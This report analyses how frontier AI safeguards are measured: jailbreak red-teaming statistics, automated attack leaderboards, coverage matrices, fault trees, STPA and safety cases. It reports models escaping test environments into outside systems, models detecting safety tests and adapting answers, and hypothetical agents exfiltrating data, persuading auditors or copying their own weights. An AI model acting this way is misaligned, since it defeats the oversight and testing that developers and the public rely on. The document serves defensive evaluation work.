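| Fixed test set | How often a safeguard blocks known harmful material, or blocks harmless material by mistake | A threshold for one safeguard, such as the output classifier's 95% |
| Human red-teaming | How much time or money a skilled person needs to get through | A standard of attacker effort, such as R1's 200 hours |
| Automated red-teaming | How many of a large number of machine-made attacks work | A minimum standard, and a repeat check after every update |
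| Real use | False alarms, repair times and the abuse that someone noticed | R3's deadline, and some of the assumptions behind R1 |

None of this evidence can prove that something never happens, as R2 requires. If a hired team tries for six months and fails to steal the weights, the developer has learned only about that team. The tests also don't measure risk directly. Clymer and colleagues observe that red-teaming results are hard to connect to real decisions, and the developer has to make that connection in its safety case.

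### Fixed test sets

A fixed test set is a stored list of requests. It costs little to run, so the developer can use it on every new version to see whether refusals have improved, as OpenAI did when it compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. It is much less useful for measuring how well safeguards resist attackers, who can make up requests that aren't on the list.

The score also depends on who wrote the list of requests. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) mentions Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model refuses 98% of bioweapons requests. Such a figure needs explaining because it depends on the mix of requests. A model that refused all of 900 crude requests and half of 100 well-disguised ones would score 95% overall, but only 50% on the disguised requests, which are the ones a determined novice would send.

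A good test set also includes harmless requests, for the same reason that R1's output classifier has two thresholds. SecureBio's benchmark, *BioTIER* (2026), grades biological requests by risk and recommends different levels of access for different grades. A developer could use it to check whether its tier for vetted users answers a professional's questions while its public app refuses them, which a single refusal rate can't show.

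Even a very low rate of mistakes may be too high for a popular product. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of 10 million daily requests, it raises

10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000

false alarms a day. At five minutes each, staff would need 833 hours to read them, which is more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts.

Showing that a safeguard rarely refuses legitimate requests takes a large test set. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screening layer for AI agents that design genetic material. The layer refused none of 288 legitimate plans, which gives a 95% upper bound of 1.03% on its false refusal rate. At 10 million requests a day, that rate would mean 103,000 false refusals a day. The 288 plans also came from only three templates. If plans from the same template tend to pass or fail together, the test is closer to three trials than to 288, and the 95% upper bound for three trials with no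 refusals is 63%.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

The calculation behind such a bound is short, and it works for attacks as well. Suppose that 300 attempts to get past the safeguards all fail. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

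If *p* were above this bound, the testers would have had at least one success more than 95% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound, so 3,000 attempts with no successes would lower it to about 0.1%.

A bound of 1% per attempt is not very reassuring, since someone with a 1% chance each time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. The larger problem is that the formula assumes the chance of success stays constant, but attackers learn. Suppose a tester's chance of success is 0.1% on each of the first 100 attempts and doubles after every 100, as they work out how the filter behaves. They have about a 50% chance of failing all of the first 300 attempts, and the developer could then report a bound of 1%. Over the next 300 attempts, the same tester has a 99.7% chance of succeeding at least once.

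Attack attempts are rarely independent. If a tester rewords one idea 300 times and the filter recognises the idea, all 300 attempts will fail, and the developer will have learned about only one attack.

For R1, it makes more sense to count testers than attempts, with each tester getting the full 200 hours. Learning then doesn't invalidate the calculation, because it happens within each trial. But if ten testers all fail, the upper bound is still 26%, so as many as one in four similar people might succeed. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 testers and 60,000 hours, or roughly 30 years of full-time work for one person. No developer is likely to pay for that before a release. A developer can instead use testers who are much more skilled than the novice in R1, reasoning that if ten experts can't get through in 200 hours, a beginner probably won't. That reasoning relies on a judgment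 about people that can't be derived from the statistics.

### How long the experts need

The most useful public series of expert times comes from the UK government's testers. For the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, specialists posed as attackers and looked for universal jailbreaks. They found one in every system they tested, and these jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden information about as accurate as a similar model would give without safeguards. Davies, who works at the Institute, gave further figures that month, and results for two OpenAI models followed in 2026:

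| System tested | Subject | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| A leading system from 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes, with a publicly known weakness |
| Another, released six months later | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours, with a new jailbreak |
| One model in Davies' talk | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful content | About 10 minutes |
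| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 (before its 2026 launch) | Cyberattacks | Some within hours; at least one in every round of testing |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from The Decoder, which reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had picked out, including multi-step tasks. The last row comes from OpenAI's system card, as summarised by the security vendor Penligent. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks on GPT-5.6 before release, but the Institute expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

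The first two rows show a real improvement of roughly 40-fold, at least in biology, but the table as a whole doesn't show a trend. The six hours for GPT-5.5 doesn't show a decline from seven, because both the subject and the model had changed. The ten-minute result for "other harmful content" may not have included cyberattacks, so it's unclear how much protection against those has improved. All of the times are far below R1's 200 hours, though the Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts.

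Safeguards differ between companies and between categories of misuse at least as much as they have changed over time. The Institute found that some very recent systems could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others held out for many hours. Even within one category of misuse, some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. The Institute attributed most of the variation to how much effort each company had put into its defences. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break, so a developer can't assume that greater capability will make its next model safer. In data from a public attack competition, scores on a standard test of ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

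The amount an expert can accomplish in an hour also varies. One specialist may already know a method that another would take a week to discover, and the second test of a product usually goes faster than the first. To compare this year's 200-hour test with next year's, the hypothetical developer should keep some of the same testers, add new ones, and record what each of them knew at the start.

### Letting machines attack

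Human testers are expensive and get tired, so developers also use automated red-teaming, in which software generates attacks and scores the answers. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (about 80 years on a single GPU) to search for universal jailbreaks, and it planned to continue the search after release.

This figure measures OpenAI's search effort rather than the strength of the safeguards. The Institute still found universal jailbreaks in every round before launch. An automated search thoroughly tests the kinds of attack its designers gave it, but it may never try a kind that a person would quickly think of.

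FAR.AI's leaderboard, which put a price on breaking four models, shows both the value and the limits of the method. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, give the details. They assembled attacks from a stock of known building blocks, choosing 1,000 combinations at random and having experts guide the construction of another 500. With FAR.AI's 75% cut-off for a universal attack, the results were:

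| Model | Random attacks that were universal | Expert-guided attacks that were universal |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The experts did far better than the random search against the two weaker models, but the two methods' success rates rose and fell together across the ten combinations of model and subject (rank correlation 0.93). A developer with little money can therefore at least use a cheap random search to find where its defences are weakest.

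The two zeros for the stronger models are compatible with hundreds of thousands of undiscovered universal jailbreaks. The building blocks can form more than 100 million valid combinations. If the 1,000 random attacks were a fair sample of these, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share that are universal jailbreaks, which is 300,000 out of 100 million. The true number may well be far smaller, but the random test can't show that.

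Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. This omission and the repairs OpenAI made between the two tests probably help explain why they found nothing against GPT-5.6 Sol, when the government's experts had repeatedly succeeded against GPT-5.6. Adaptive attacks can also be automated. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

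Timm and colleagues call their test a minimum standard. A model that fails it lacks protections that other companies already use, but a model that passes may still be insecure. The invented developer could run such a test every night, treat any failure as an emergency, and never cite a pass as proof that R1 is met.

### One safeguard or the whole product

If a red team defeats the safeguards in a test of the whole product, the developer knows that the product may not meet R1 but may not know which safeguard to repair. The Frontier Model Forum explains that testing safeguards separately finds specific weaknesses earlier, while testing them together can reveal problems among parts that work correctly in isolation. It recommends neither approach over the other.

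A separate test can also go out of date even when the safeguard hasn't changed. If the developer replaces its main model with a more capable one but keeps the old output classifier, the new model may be able to follow and answer requests that the classifier can't understand. The classifier would get the same score on its old test, but the product would be easier to attack. The Institute gives this as one reason greater ability can weaken a system's protection.

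Some safeguards work well until someone attacks them, so a developer that runs only a fixed test can record a success and miss the weakness. In October 2026 the Institute reported that data filtering in open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

Tools add further ways to fail. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends that evaluators test biological AI agents together with their tools, not only the underlying model. The checks it recommends include whether the agent splits dangerous projects into harmless-looking tasks, whether errors build on each other, and whether anyone can interrupt the agent or recover after a failed action. For the invented developer, a test of the bare API is therefore weak evidence about a customer's product that adds web search and a laboratory database.

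Developers should test the same version of a system that they release. After the Institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI made several updates. The Decoder reports that a configuration problem in the deployed version then prevented the Institute from verifying how well the final configuration worked. The six-hour figure therefore describes the system before those updates, and nobody outside the company had confirmed that the updates worked.

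### Evidence from real use

After release, the developer has far more data than any test could produce. OpenAI reproduces the jailbreaks that people report for GPT-5.6, blocks them and tests again. The dates of these steps are the best evidence of whether a requirement like R3 is met. Real traffic is also the best place to measure false alarms, because it contains the odd but innocent questions that test writers forget.

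Reviewing real traffic often fails to reveal what the safeguards miss. If 100 of 10 million daily requests are real attempts to build a weapon, and staff read 10,000 requests chosen at random, they have only about a 10% chance of seeing any of those attempts. A month with no detected abuse could mean that nobody tried or that the monitors missed the attempts.

The developer can roughly estimate how much abuse it misses by comparing what its monitors find with what outside tips reveal. Suppose that in one year the monitors identify 60 abusive accounts and tips identify 20, including 12 the monitors had already found. The monitors therefore caught 60% of the accounts in the tips. If they caught 60% of all abusive accounts, there were about 100, and since the two methods together found 68, another 32 went unnoticed. This estimate assumes that abusers who attract tips are typical. A careful attacker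 who tells nobody is less likely to appear in either count, so the number of unnoticed accounts is probably higher.

### GovAI's proposed common standard

Because there are so many ways to measure safeguards, two companies can both publish honest figures that nobody can compare. This already causes problems for governments. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, from the nonprofit SecureBio, describes how US officials improvised when they feared that people could get around Claude Fable's safeguards, and passed on their concerns informally. With an agreed test, they could at least have debated its result.

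In 2026, GovAI proposed the beginnings of such a standard for biological misuse. It makes seven recommendations under four principles:

| Principle | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Companies' results should be comparable | 1. Report performance on shared benchmarks, by category of biological risk, with false-positive rates on harmless prompts. 2. Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how well the model performs when they do |
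| Results should reflect how people get the model | 3. Judge the safeguards for each major deployment configuration, and not once per model |
| Safeguards change | 4. State how the requirements tighten as a model gives more biological help within one capability tier. 5. Report how the company reassesses its safeguards when new findings appear |
| Legitimate science should continue | 6. Set up trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more capable. 7. Add oversight to compensate for any restrictions the company relaxes |

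The second recommendation would solve a problem with most published results. A plain success rate counts all jailbreaks equally, but one that impairs the model's abilities is much less dangerous than one that leaves them intact. Anthropic measured this loss of ability for its classifiers, but few readers could compare its numbers with another company's.

The fourth is the most demanding. A model that barely crosses one capability threshold can have the same safeguards as a model that nearly reaches the next. Under GovAI's proposal, the invented developer would have to say in advance how R1 would change if a later model helped novices twice as much. It might raise the 200 hours to 400, or lower the number of usable answers it tolerates from ten to five. Companies may resist, because this would commit them to more expensive safeguards before they know whether they can build them.

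A shared benchmark such as BioTIER could give every company the same questions, but once developers know a test, they can train their models to pass it, deliberately or not. The scores will be more informative if outsiders withhold some of the questions from developers and replace them regularly, but somebody then has to pay those outsiders and trust them with a collection of dangerous questions.

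GovAI also sketches composite "safeguard levels", which would combine results across a product's defences to judge whether they are adequate against a particular kind of attacker. The same product's defences might be adequate against novices but not against an organised group. GovAI says that current evaluations mostly cover the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release, so its framework includes questions about those too.

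A composite level would depend heavily on how the separate results are combined. On a scale from 0 to 4, a product might score 4 for its filters, 4 for access control and 1 for monitoring. The average, 3, hides the weakness that a patient attacker would use. The lowest score, 1, may be too harsh if the filters alone would stop a novice. No simple rule will be right for every attacker, and the evidence may not be good enough for a single level yet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, declined to recommend an ideal combination of safeguards in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), because measuring their resilience to new attacks was still an active area of research. Companies could follow the first three recommendations now. If they also publish a composite level, they should print the separate scores beside it.

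### What weakens the evidence

Developers usually choose their own tests, with good reason, because they know the product best and can prepare a test before outsiders have access. But whoever chooses the test also influences the result, even unintentionally. When the UK AI Security Institute jailbroke GPT-5.5, it used requests that OpenAI had selected. That hardly matters when the attack succeeds, but a failure would have left open whether other requests were easier to jailbreak. The choice of attacks can also mislead. In a November 2026 case study, the Institute showed that this choice alone can undermine claims that monitors are reliable. Its earlier advice to involve third parties addresses part of the problem, provided that they can change the test.

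A test can also be too short to find a jailbreak. If the Institute's experts had stopped after five hours, they would have reported no universal jailbreak for the system that took them more than seven. Outside testers often get only a short period before a launch. A developer could wait until the 200-hour test is finished before setting a launch date, though it would lose some weeks of sales.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so Apollo Research could infer little from Astra's low rates of misbehaviour. According to a report on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page in early December 2026, OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

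For R1, this could make the safeguards look stronger than they are. The model might refuse more often in a test than with real users, or it might give a jailbroken tester deliberately poor answers, so that the developer grades a dangerous bypass as harmless. A separate classifier that only sorts text is less likely to cause this problem than a model that reasons about its situation. Testers can also reduce the problem by using ordinary accounts on the released product, where their requests look like everyone else's.

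Finally, outsiders never see some of the results. Developers and testers give several reasons, some of them convincing. A detailed description of a successful attack could help someone repeat it, so Timm and colleagues sent their full transcripts privately to the affected companies. The Institute keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse. It didn't name the systems in its 40-fold comparison, and says its report is meant to show broad trends, not to rank developers. It also accepts that some details of a company's safeguards are commercially sensitive and needn't be shared with everyone involved.

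These reasons justify hiding a method or a question, but not how many testers took part, how long they had, which version they attacked or whether they succeeded. For tests of dangerous abilities, a standard called STREAM already sets out what outsiders need to know to review chemical and biological benchmark results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three companies' reports against it. Safeguard tests need such a standard at least as much, because their results depend on the attacker as well as the model.

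Without such a rule, a company could mislead its readers while publishing only true results. Suppose it hires five red teams, each with a 50% chance of breaking the product. There is a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) that at least one team finds nothing, and the company could publish that team's report and keep the others private. Announcing every test before it begins would make this much harder, because readers could ask about the four unpublished tests.

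## Checking that every requirement is covered

Suppose ten experts each attack the invented developer's app for 200 hours, and none gets ten usable answers. The developer now has good evidence about the app, but much less about the version it offers to vetted biologists, which has a looser filter. The experts tested the *strength* of the safeguards, meaning how well they work where they run. *Coverage* is the extent to which working safeguards meet every requirement on every relevant pathway and in every *deployment configuration*. A configuration is one way of offering the model, with its own product, users, tools and active safeguards.

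A strong safeguard can still miss a lot of dangerous activity if its coverage is poor. If a monitor catches 99% of the dangerous activity in the traffic it checks, but checks only 90% of all traffic, it catches 0.99 × 0.90 = 89.1% overall. Improving the monitor to 99.9% raises this only to 89.9%, while running the original monitor on 99% of traffic raises it to 98.0%. These figures are optimistic because they assume that dangerous activity is spread evenly across traffic, whereas an attacker who discovers the unchecked traffic will do everything there.

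### A matrix for R1 to R3

A *traceability matrix* is a table that links each requirement to its safeguards and each safeguard to its evidence. The invented developer starts by listing, for each configuration, the safeguards it has already chosen. R2 protects machines rather than products, so in the R2 rows each column stands for the machines that run the model for that configuration's purpose.

| What must hold | App | API and customers' products | Vetted access | Internal use |
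|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: a novice's requests don't produce usable answers | Data filtering, refusal training, output classifier, probe | Same as app | Same, with a looser classifier | Outside R1 |
| R1: one person can't keep trying | Account monitoring | Account monitoring, with an ID for each customer's user | Account monitoring, physical key at login | Outside R1 |
| R2: one bribed employee can't release the weights | Two-person approval, encryption | Same | Same | Same |
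| R2: staff notice a theft before it is complete | Cap on outgoing data, staff watching the logs | Same | Same | Same |
| R3: staff hear of a bypass and start a repair | Reporting queue, on-call team | Same | Same | Outside R3 |
| R3: someone withdraws the feature if the repair is late | On-call lead | On-call lead | (empty) | Outside R3 |

To check the matrix in the forward direction, the developer identifies which safeguard satisfies each requirement in every configuration and what evidence shows that it works there. In the last row, the developer can't name a safeguard for vetted access. The on-call lead can switch off features in the app and the API, but another team set up vetted access later and never gave the lead a switch for it. If a bypass there takes five days to repair, it stays open that whole time and the developer breaks R3. The developer can build the switch or suspend vetted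 access until it has one.

The developer found this gap because it had split R3 into two parts. If R3 had been a single row, the vetted column would have listed the reporting queue and the on-call team and looked complete.

The other fault is a safeguard that the matrix lists but that is switched off. The matrix shows a cap on outgoing data for the research machines because the design documents include one. An engineer tests the cap by trying to send a large harmless file out of each group of machines. The transfer is held to one megabyte per second everywhere except on the research machines, where it runs at 100 megabytes per second. Staff had switched off the cap there months earlier to move some training data and never switched it back on. At that speed a thief could copy two terabytes in under six hours instead of 23 days, so the people watching the logs might have only one night to notice.

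Only a test on the running system could reveal this, so a cell should record whether the safeguard is on, when staff last tested it in that configuration and what they found. GovAI's proposal to report safeguards for each major configuration would let outsiders ask for the same information.

To check in the backward direction, the developer starts from each safeguard and looks for the requirement that justifies it. Four entries, again invented, might look like this:

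| Safeguard | Requirement | Latest result | Where staff tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output classifier | R1 | Blocked 96% of harmful test answers | App |
| Cap on outgoing data | R2 | Failed on the research machines | All machines |
| Power to withdraw a feature | R3 | Worked in a drill | App and API |
| Malware filter | None | Blocked 90% of test requests | App |

The classifier's 96% is little evidence of how well it works under vetted access, where the setting is looser. The malware filter isn't linked to any requirement. Perhaps someone added it after a worrying news story. The developer could remove the filter, but more likely the developer wants to prevent cyberattacks and has never written that down. Until that requirement is written, nobody can say how strong the filter must be or whether the API needs one too. If an engineer wants to remove the probe to save computing power, the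 backward links also show which requirement to test again.

### Requirements that nobody wrote

A matrix can have recent evidence in every cell and still have no row for a serious danger. The cells marked "Outside R1" are a good place to start looking for missing dangers. R1 applies from the first outside user, so it doesn't cover a contractor with a staff account. None of the three requirements covers harm the model does without anyone asking it to.

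Companies may tend to miss dangers of this kind. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, many of their frameworks focus mainly on what a model can do and how it tends to behave, while regulators increasingly also consider how it is configured and where it operates. A developer that derives its requirements only from a list of dangerous abilities has no particular reason to think about its own test machines.

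*Fault tree analysis* is a more systematic way to look. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) traces it to Bell Laboratories, which introduced it in 1962 to assess a missile launch control system, and Boeing adopted it for civil aircraft from 1966. Engineers put an unwanted event at the top and work backwards through its possible causes. They join causes with AND if all of them must occur, and with OR if any one is enough. For the harm in R2, a small tree might be:

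outsiders run the model without its safeguards =
(criminals reach the weights AND nobody stops the copying)
OR (an employee publishes the weights by mistake)
OR (the model copies out its own weights AND nobody stops it)

A *minimal cut set* is a smallest combination of failures that is enough to cause the top event. The mistake alone is a minimal cut set, but R2 names only a criminal group and its bribed employee. The developer should either widen R2 or write another requirement to cover the mistake.

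Adding probabilities to the tree can also show which cause matters most. Suppose criminals have a 5% chance of reaching the weights in a given year and, if they do, a 10% chance of copying them unhindered. The risk from theft is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%. If a careless release, which no requirement mentions, has a 1% chance of happening, it is twice as likely as a theft.

Nobody has a good figure for the third branch. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, points out that for catastrophic AI risks people dispute the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers. Some engineers would leave out the model copying itself, while others would give it several branches. A fault tree makes such a disagreement visible but doesn't settle it, because each team will build the tree from its own beliefs about the scenario.

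Fault trees also become unwieldy for large systems, and they represent time poorly, which makes them awkward to use for R3. A tree can include "the repair failed", but it can't easily show that a repair worked only at hour 80 because a customer had held back the report for a day.

### Looking for unsafe decisions

*System-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, looks for unsafe decisions as well as broken parts. Engineers use it in aviation, rail and defence, among other industries. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out its four stages:

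1. List the losses to avoid and the hazards, or dangerous states of the system, that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure: who or what gives instructions, to whom, and what feedback comes back. A controller can be a person, a team or a program.
3. For each instruction, ask how it could cause a hazard.
4. Work out why that might happen.

Stage three uses four fixed questions. The invented developer can apply them to the on-call lead's power to withdraw a feature:

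| Question | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|
| What if nobody gives the instruction? | The lead has no switch for vetted access |
| What if giving it causes harm? | The lead switches off a filter that protected another product |
| What if it comes at the wrong time? | The lead waits until Monday because sales staff object |
| What if it lasts too long or not long enough? | A manager restores the feature before the repair works |

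The first answer reveals the same gap as the empty cell. The last two are new, because the matrix shows that the lead has a switch in the app and the API but not whether anyone can pressure the lead not to use it. They suggest adding a requirement that nobody with a sales target may delay a withdrawal.

Mylius applied STPA to an existing sketch of a safety case for an imaginary AI company. The company has an AI agent working on its research, isn't sure it can trust the agent, and uses monitors and human auditors to stop it from sending out secret code. Mylius started with a list of 18 hazards and followed one of them, the agent sending sensitive data to outsiders. The causes included:

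- The team in charge of shutting down the agent notices an attempt but delays, because the company wants the research finished and the security staff lack the authority to insist.
- A command to clear the agent's memory fails because of a bug, and nothing confirms whether it worked.
- The agent persuades a human auditor that suspicious work is harmless, and nobody checks the auditor's decision.

Only the second of these is mainly a software fault. A red team testing the monitors might never encounter the others, since tests don't usually reproduce the pressure an impatient research director puts on staff. Mylius suggests using STPA to check whether an existing safety case omits anything, and notes that language models could do part of this work because STPA's questions are fixed.

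This demonstration is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The original sketch did not aim to be exhaustive, so it isn't surprising that a longer analysis found more. Mylius worked from a published description instead of a real company's system, chose four unsafe actions as illustrations, and does not claim that other systematic methods would miss them. Nobody has compared STPA with an equally long workshop of experts, which is closer to what developers do now. The best evidence on how much work STPA takes comes from Google, where two engineers spent five months part-time applying it to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and Google judged in hindsight that correcting them early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That much engineering time costs little compared with a single bad outage, but the service wasn't a frontier model.

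Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, also adapted STPA to AI, in a guideline called PHASE. They found that it can detect possible sources of harm in an AI system's development as well as its operation, which matters for a developer whose requirements apply only from launch day. They also identified uncertainty about what a system can do as a particular difficulty in analysing AI.

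### The gap in OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal cybersecurity test in which models running with reduced safeguards got past their isolation controls and into Hugging Face's systems. Both faults in the invented matrix were present, because OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards and was not monitoring the models.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI explained how its monitoring had left such gaps. It had focused on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest workloads because they can combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. It had not monitored all the training and inference (running a model to produce output) that used tools.

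IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI ran a monitor on its internal coding agents for five months and checked tens of millions of records of their work. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and no real conversation raised an alert of the highest severity. These results are reassuring about the coding agents, but they provide no evidence about evaluations that the monitor didn't check.

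It was reasonable to monitor the riskiest work first, since monitoring is expensive. But a company can only rank its workloads by risk if it knows roughly what its models can do, and OpenAI had underestimated this one. The new rules depend less on such a ranking:

| Model | What OpenAI must monitor |
|---|---|
| Any model at least as capable as Sol | All reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools |
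| Astra, since 7 August | All other inference with tools as well |

The word "all" makes the rule much easier to check, because a single unmonitored evaluation breaks it. The condition "at least as capable as Sol" is harder to check, because a model can pass that level partway through training and OpenAI's post doesn't explain how staff would know when it had. Monitoring any run that might reach that level would be safer.

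OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which is sensible because staff may be tired, busy or attached to their experiment.

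An early test came on 20 September, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this promptly, so coverage was adequate. But if the alert was of the most serious kind, staff paused the work roughly two hours past the 30-minute limit.

OpenAI's monitoring overhead is about 20% of the compute being monitored, though it varies a good deal between workloads. At that rate, a company that monitors 40% of its inference adds 8% to its total inference compute, and one that monitors all of it adds 20%. This gives companies a strong incentive to leave some inference unmonitored, particularly if they are short of chips.

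At the same time, OpenAI began requiring stronger isolation wherever software runs code written by a model. It designed its network controls so that breaking into one workload or service is not enough to reach the internet. It also removed potentially vulnerable shared services, reduced standing access rights and began using its own models to attack the boundaries continuously. The strictest rules apply to Astra and to all cyber-related work.

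OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra until they met the new, stricter controls, and a significant number were still on hold in mid-August. It moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first. Stopping a configuration is an acceptable way to handle an empty cell, because the model doesn't need monitoring while it isn't running.

Axios reports that Anthropic, after learning of the OpenAI incident, found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations. Two leading companies had therefore overlooked much the same setup, that of their own tests. Evaluators often have to lower a model's safeguards to see what it can do, so they need other protections that stay on.

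### OpenAI's account by stage

In November, OpenAI described its safeguards across a model's whole life. It uses four kinds: training the model to behave as intended, isolation, filters that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with a response. The emphasis changes as the model moves towards release. 日本時事新聞 gives a table of the stages, shown here in shortened form with some details from the rest of its report:

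| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated machines without live internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, source code and company infrastructure | Training to behave as intended, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever outside users connect it to | Training to behave as intended, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

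The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm, and because training isn't finished at that stage. Research can also involve many actions that no person looks at individually, and unusually large set-ups, such as the 10,000 agents OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

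OpenAI has safeguards for internal deployment in the cells that the invented developer marked "Outside R1". The version its staff use has the same classifiers against cyber and biological misuse as the public version. Before a model leaves isolation, OpenAI also tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions, partly by replaying past coding work. Once the model has access to the company's systems, monitors look especially for attempts to send data out.

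OpenAI's system for stopping research models has a design worth copying. It cuts off their output at the shared infrastructure that runs them, so it works even if a researcher forgot to put a stop function in a particular program. If the stopping system itself becomes unavailable, output from frontier research models stops too. When all traffic must pass through a safeguard, coverage doesn't depend on each team installing it separately, which would let any team leave a gap. The invented developer's output classifier has the same advantage.

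A table by stage still shows much less than a full matrix. EconoTimes reports that monitoring now covers "most" internal and external uses, including all internal uses with tools, and Webindia123's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026) refers to "selected" external deployments. Outsiders can't tell from either word which uses are left out. OpenAI does name one of them, saying that it doesn't apply its misalignment monitor to Astra on the older interface.

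In offline monitoring, reviewers look at an AI agent's actions after it has taken them. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* asks companies to report the fraction of outputs they monitor for each type of deployment, because an overall figure can be high even when one type is not monitored at all. A company that monitors all 990 million outputs of its app and none of the 10 million from its research runs can truthfully report 99%. GovAI also asks how many simulated attacks reach a human reviewer, because a later filter may discard an alert that the first monitor raised correctly. According to GovAI, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published anything about this kind of monitoring.

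OpenAI found another gap even after it had improved coverage. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated the configuration error behind the September incident, and then added blocks in two independent layers. EconoTimes notes that the company did not claim its isolated environments were impossible to breach. On the day of the November publication, the same outlet reported that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped test environments. The state wants a court to order safeguards.

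### Whether coverage can be complete

A developer can show that every listed requirement has a working, recently tested safeguard in every listed configuration. The invented developer could do this check in a few weeks. The same kind of check can't show that the lists are complete, because a new model ability may create a danger that no requirement covers.

Mylius argues that a company needs a systematic method to be highly confident that it has found every significant risk. That seems right, but a systematic method isn't enough. STPA starts from losses that people already want to avoid, and a fault tree starts from an event that someone has thought of. Analysts are unlikely to consider the effects of a capability they don't know a model has.

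The developer can estimate how many hazards its analysts have missed by comparing two separate searches, as it did to estimate unnoticed abuse. If one team finds 30 hazards, another finds 24, and 18 are on both lists, the teams have found 36 different hazards out of an estimated 40, so about four remain unfound. In practice the number missed is probably higher, because two teams with similar training tend to overlook the same things. The developer can therefore use the estimate to show that a list is too short, but not to prove that it is long enough.

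Developers can also choose safeguards that depend less on knowing what a model can do. A classifier for dangerous biology works only if someone has recognised the danger in biology, whereas cutting a model off from the internet limits every kind of online harm, including kinds nobody has imagined. This is a good reason to isolate models strictly during research, when their abilities are least known. But isolation still assumes that the model can't break out, and OpenAI's models have broken out. Developers also can't isolate a product that customers buy because it can use their tools.

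The invented developer should expand the model's access no faster than it learns about the risks. Before giving the model a web browser, it should test the model with the browser in isolation, add a column to the matrix and fill every cell. It should also count incidents that match no row. If five of the last 20 incidents involved a danger that no requirement covered, the developer has good reason to delay the browser, even if every cell is full.

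## The safety case: arguing that the requirements are met

Suppose the invented developer has filled the gaps in its matrix, so that every cell has a working, recently tested safeguard. Its executives still have to decide whether the remaining danger is small enough to sell the model, and they can't tell that from the matrix. They need a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

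Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). AI researchers often borrow the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* quotes. The definition requires a safety case's argument to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" for a given application in a given environment.

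A safety case has four parts:

| Part | What it settles | For the invented developer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which system, offered to whom and for how long | This version of the model, on every product, until its withdrawal |
| Objectives | What counts as safe enough | A cap on the extra deaths expected each year, with R1 as a way to stay under it |
| Arguments | Why the system meets the objectives | Ten usable answers cost a novice more than 200 hours, and few novices will persist that long |
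| Evidence | What supports each step of the argument | Red-team results, tests on each product, repair logs and expert estimates |

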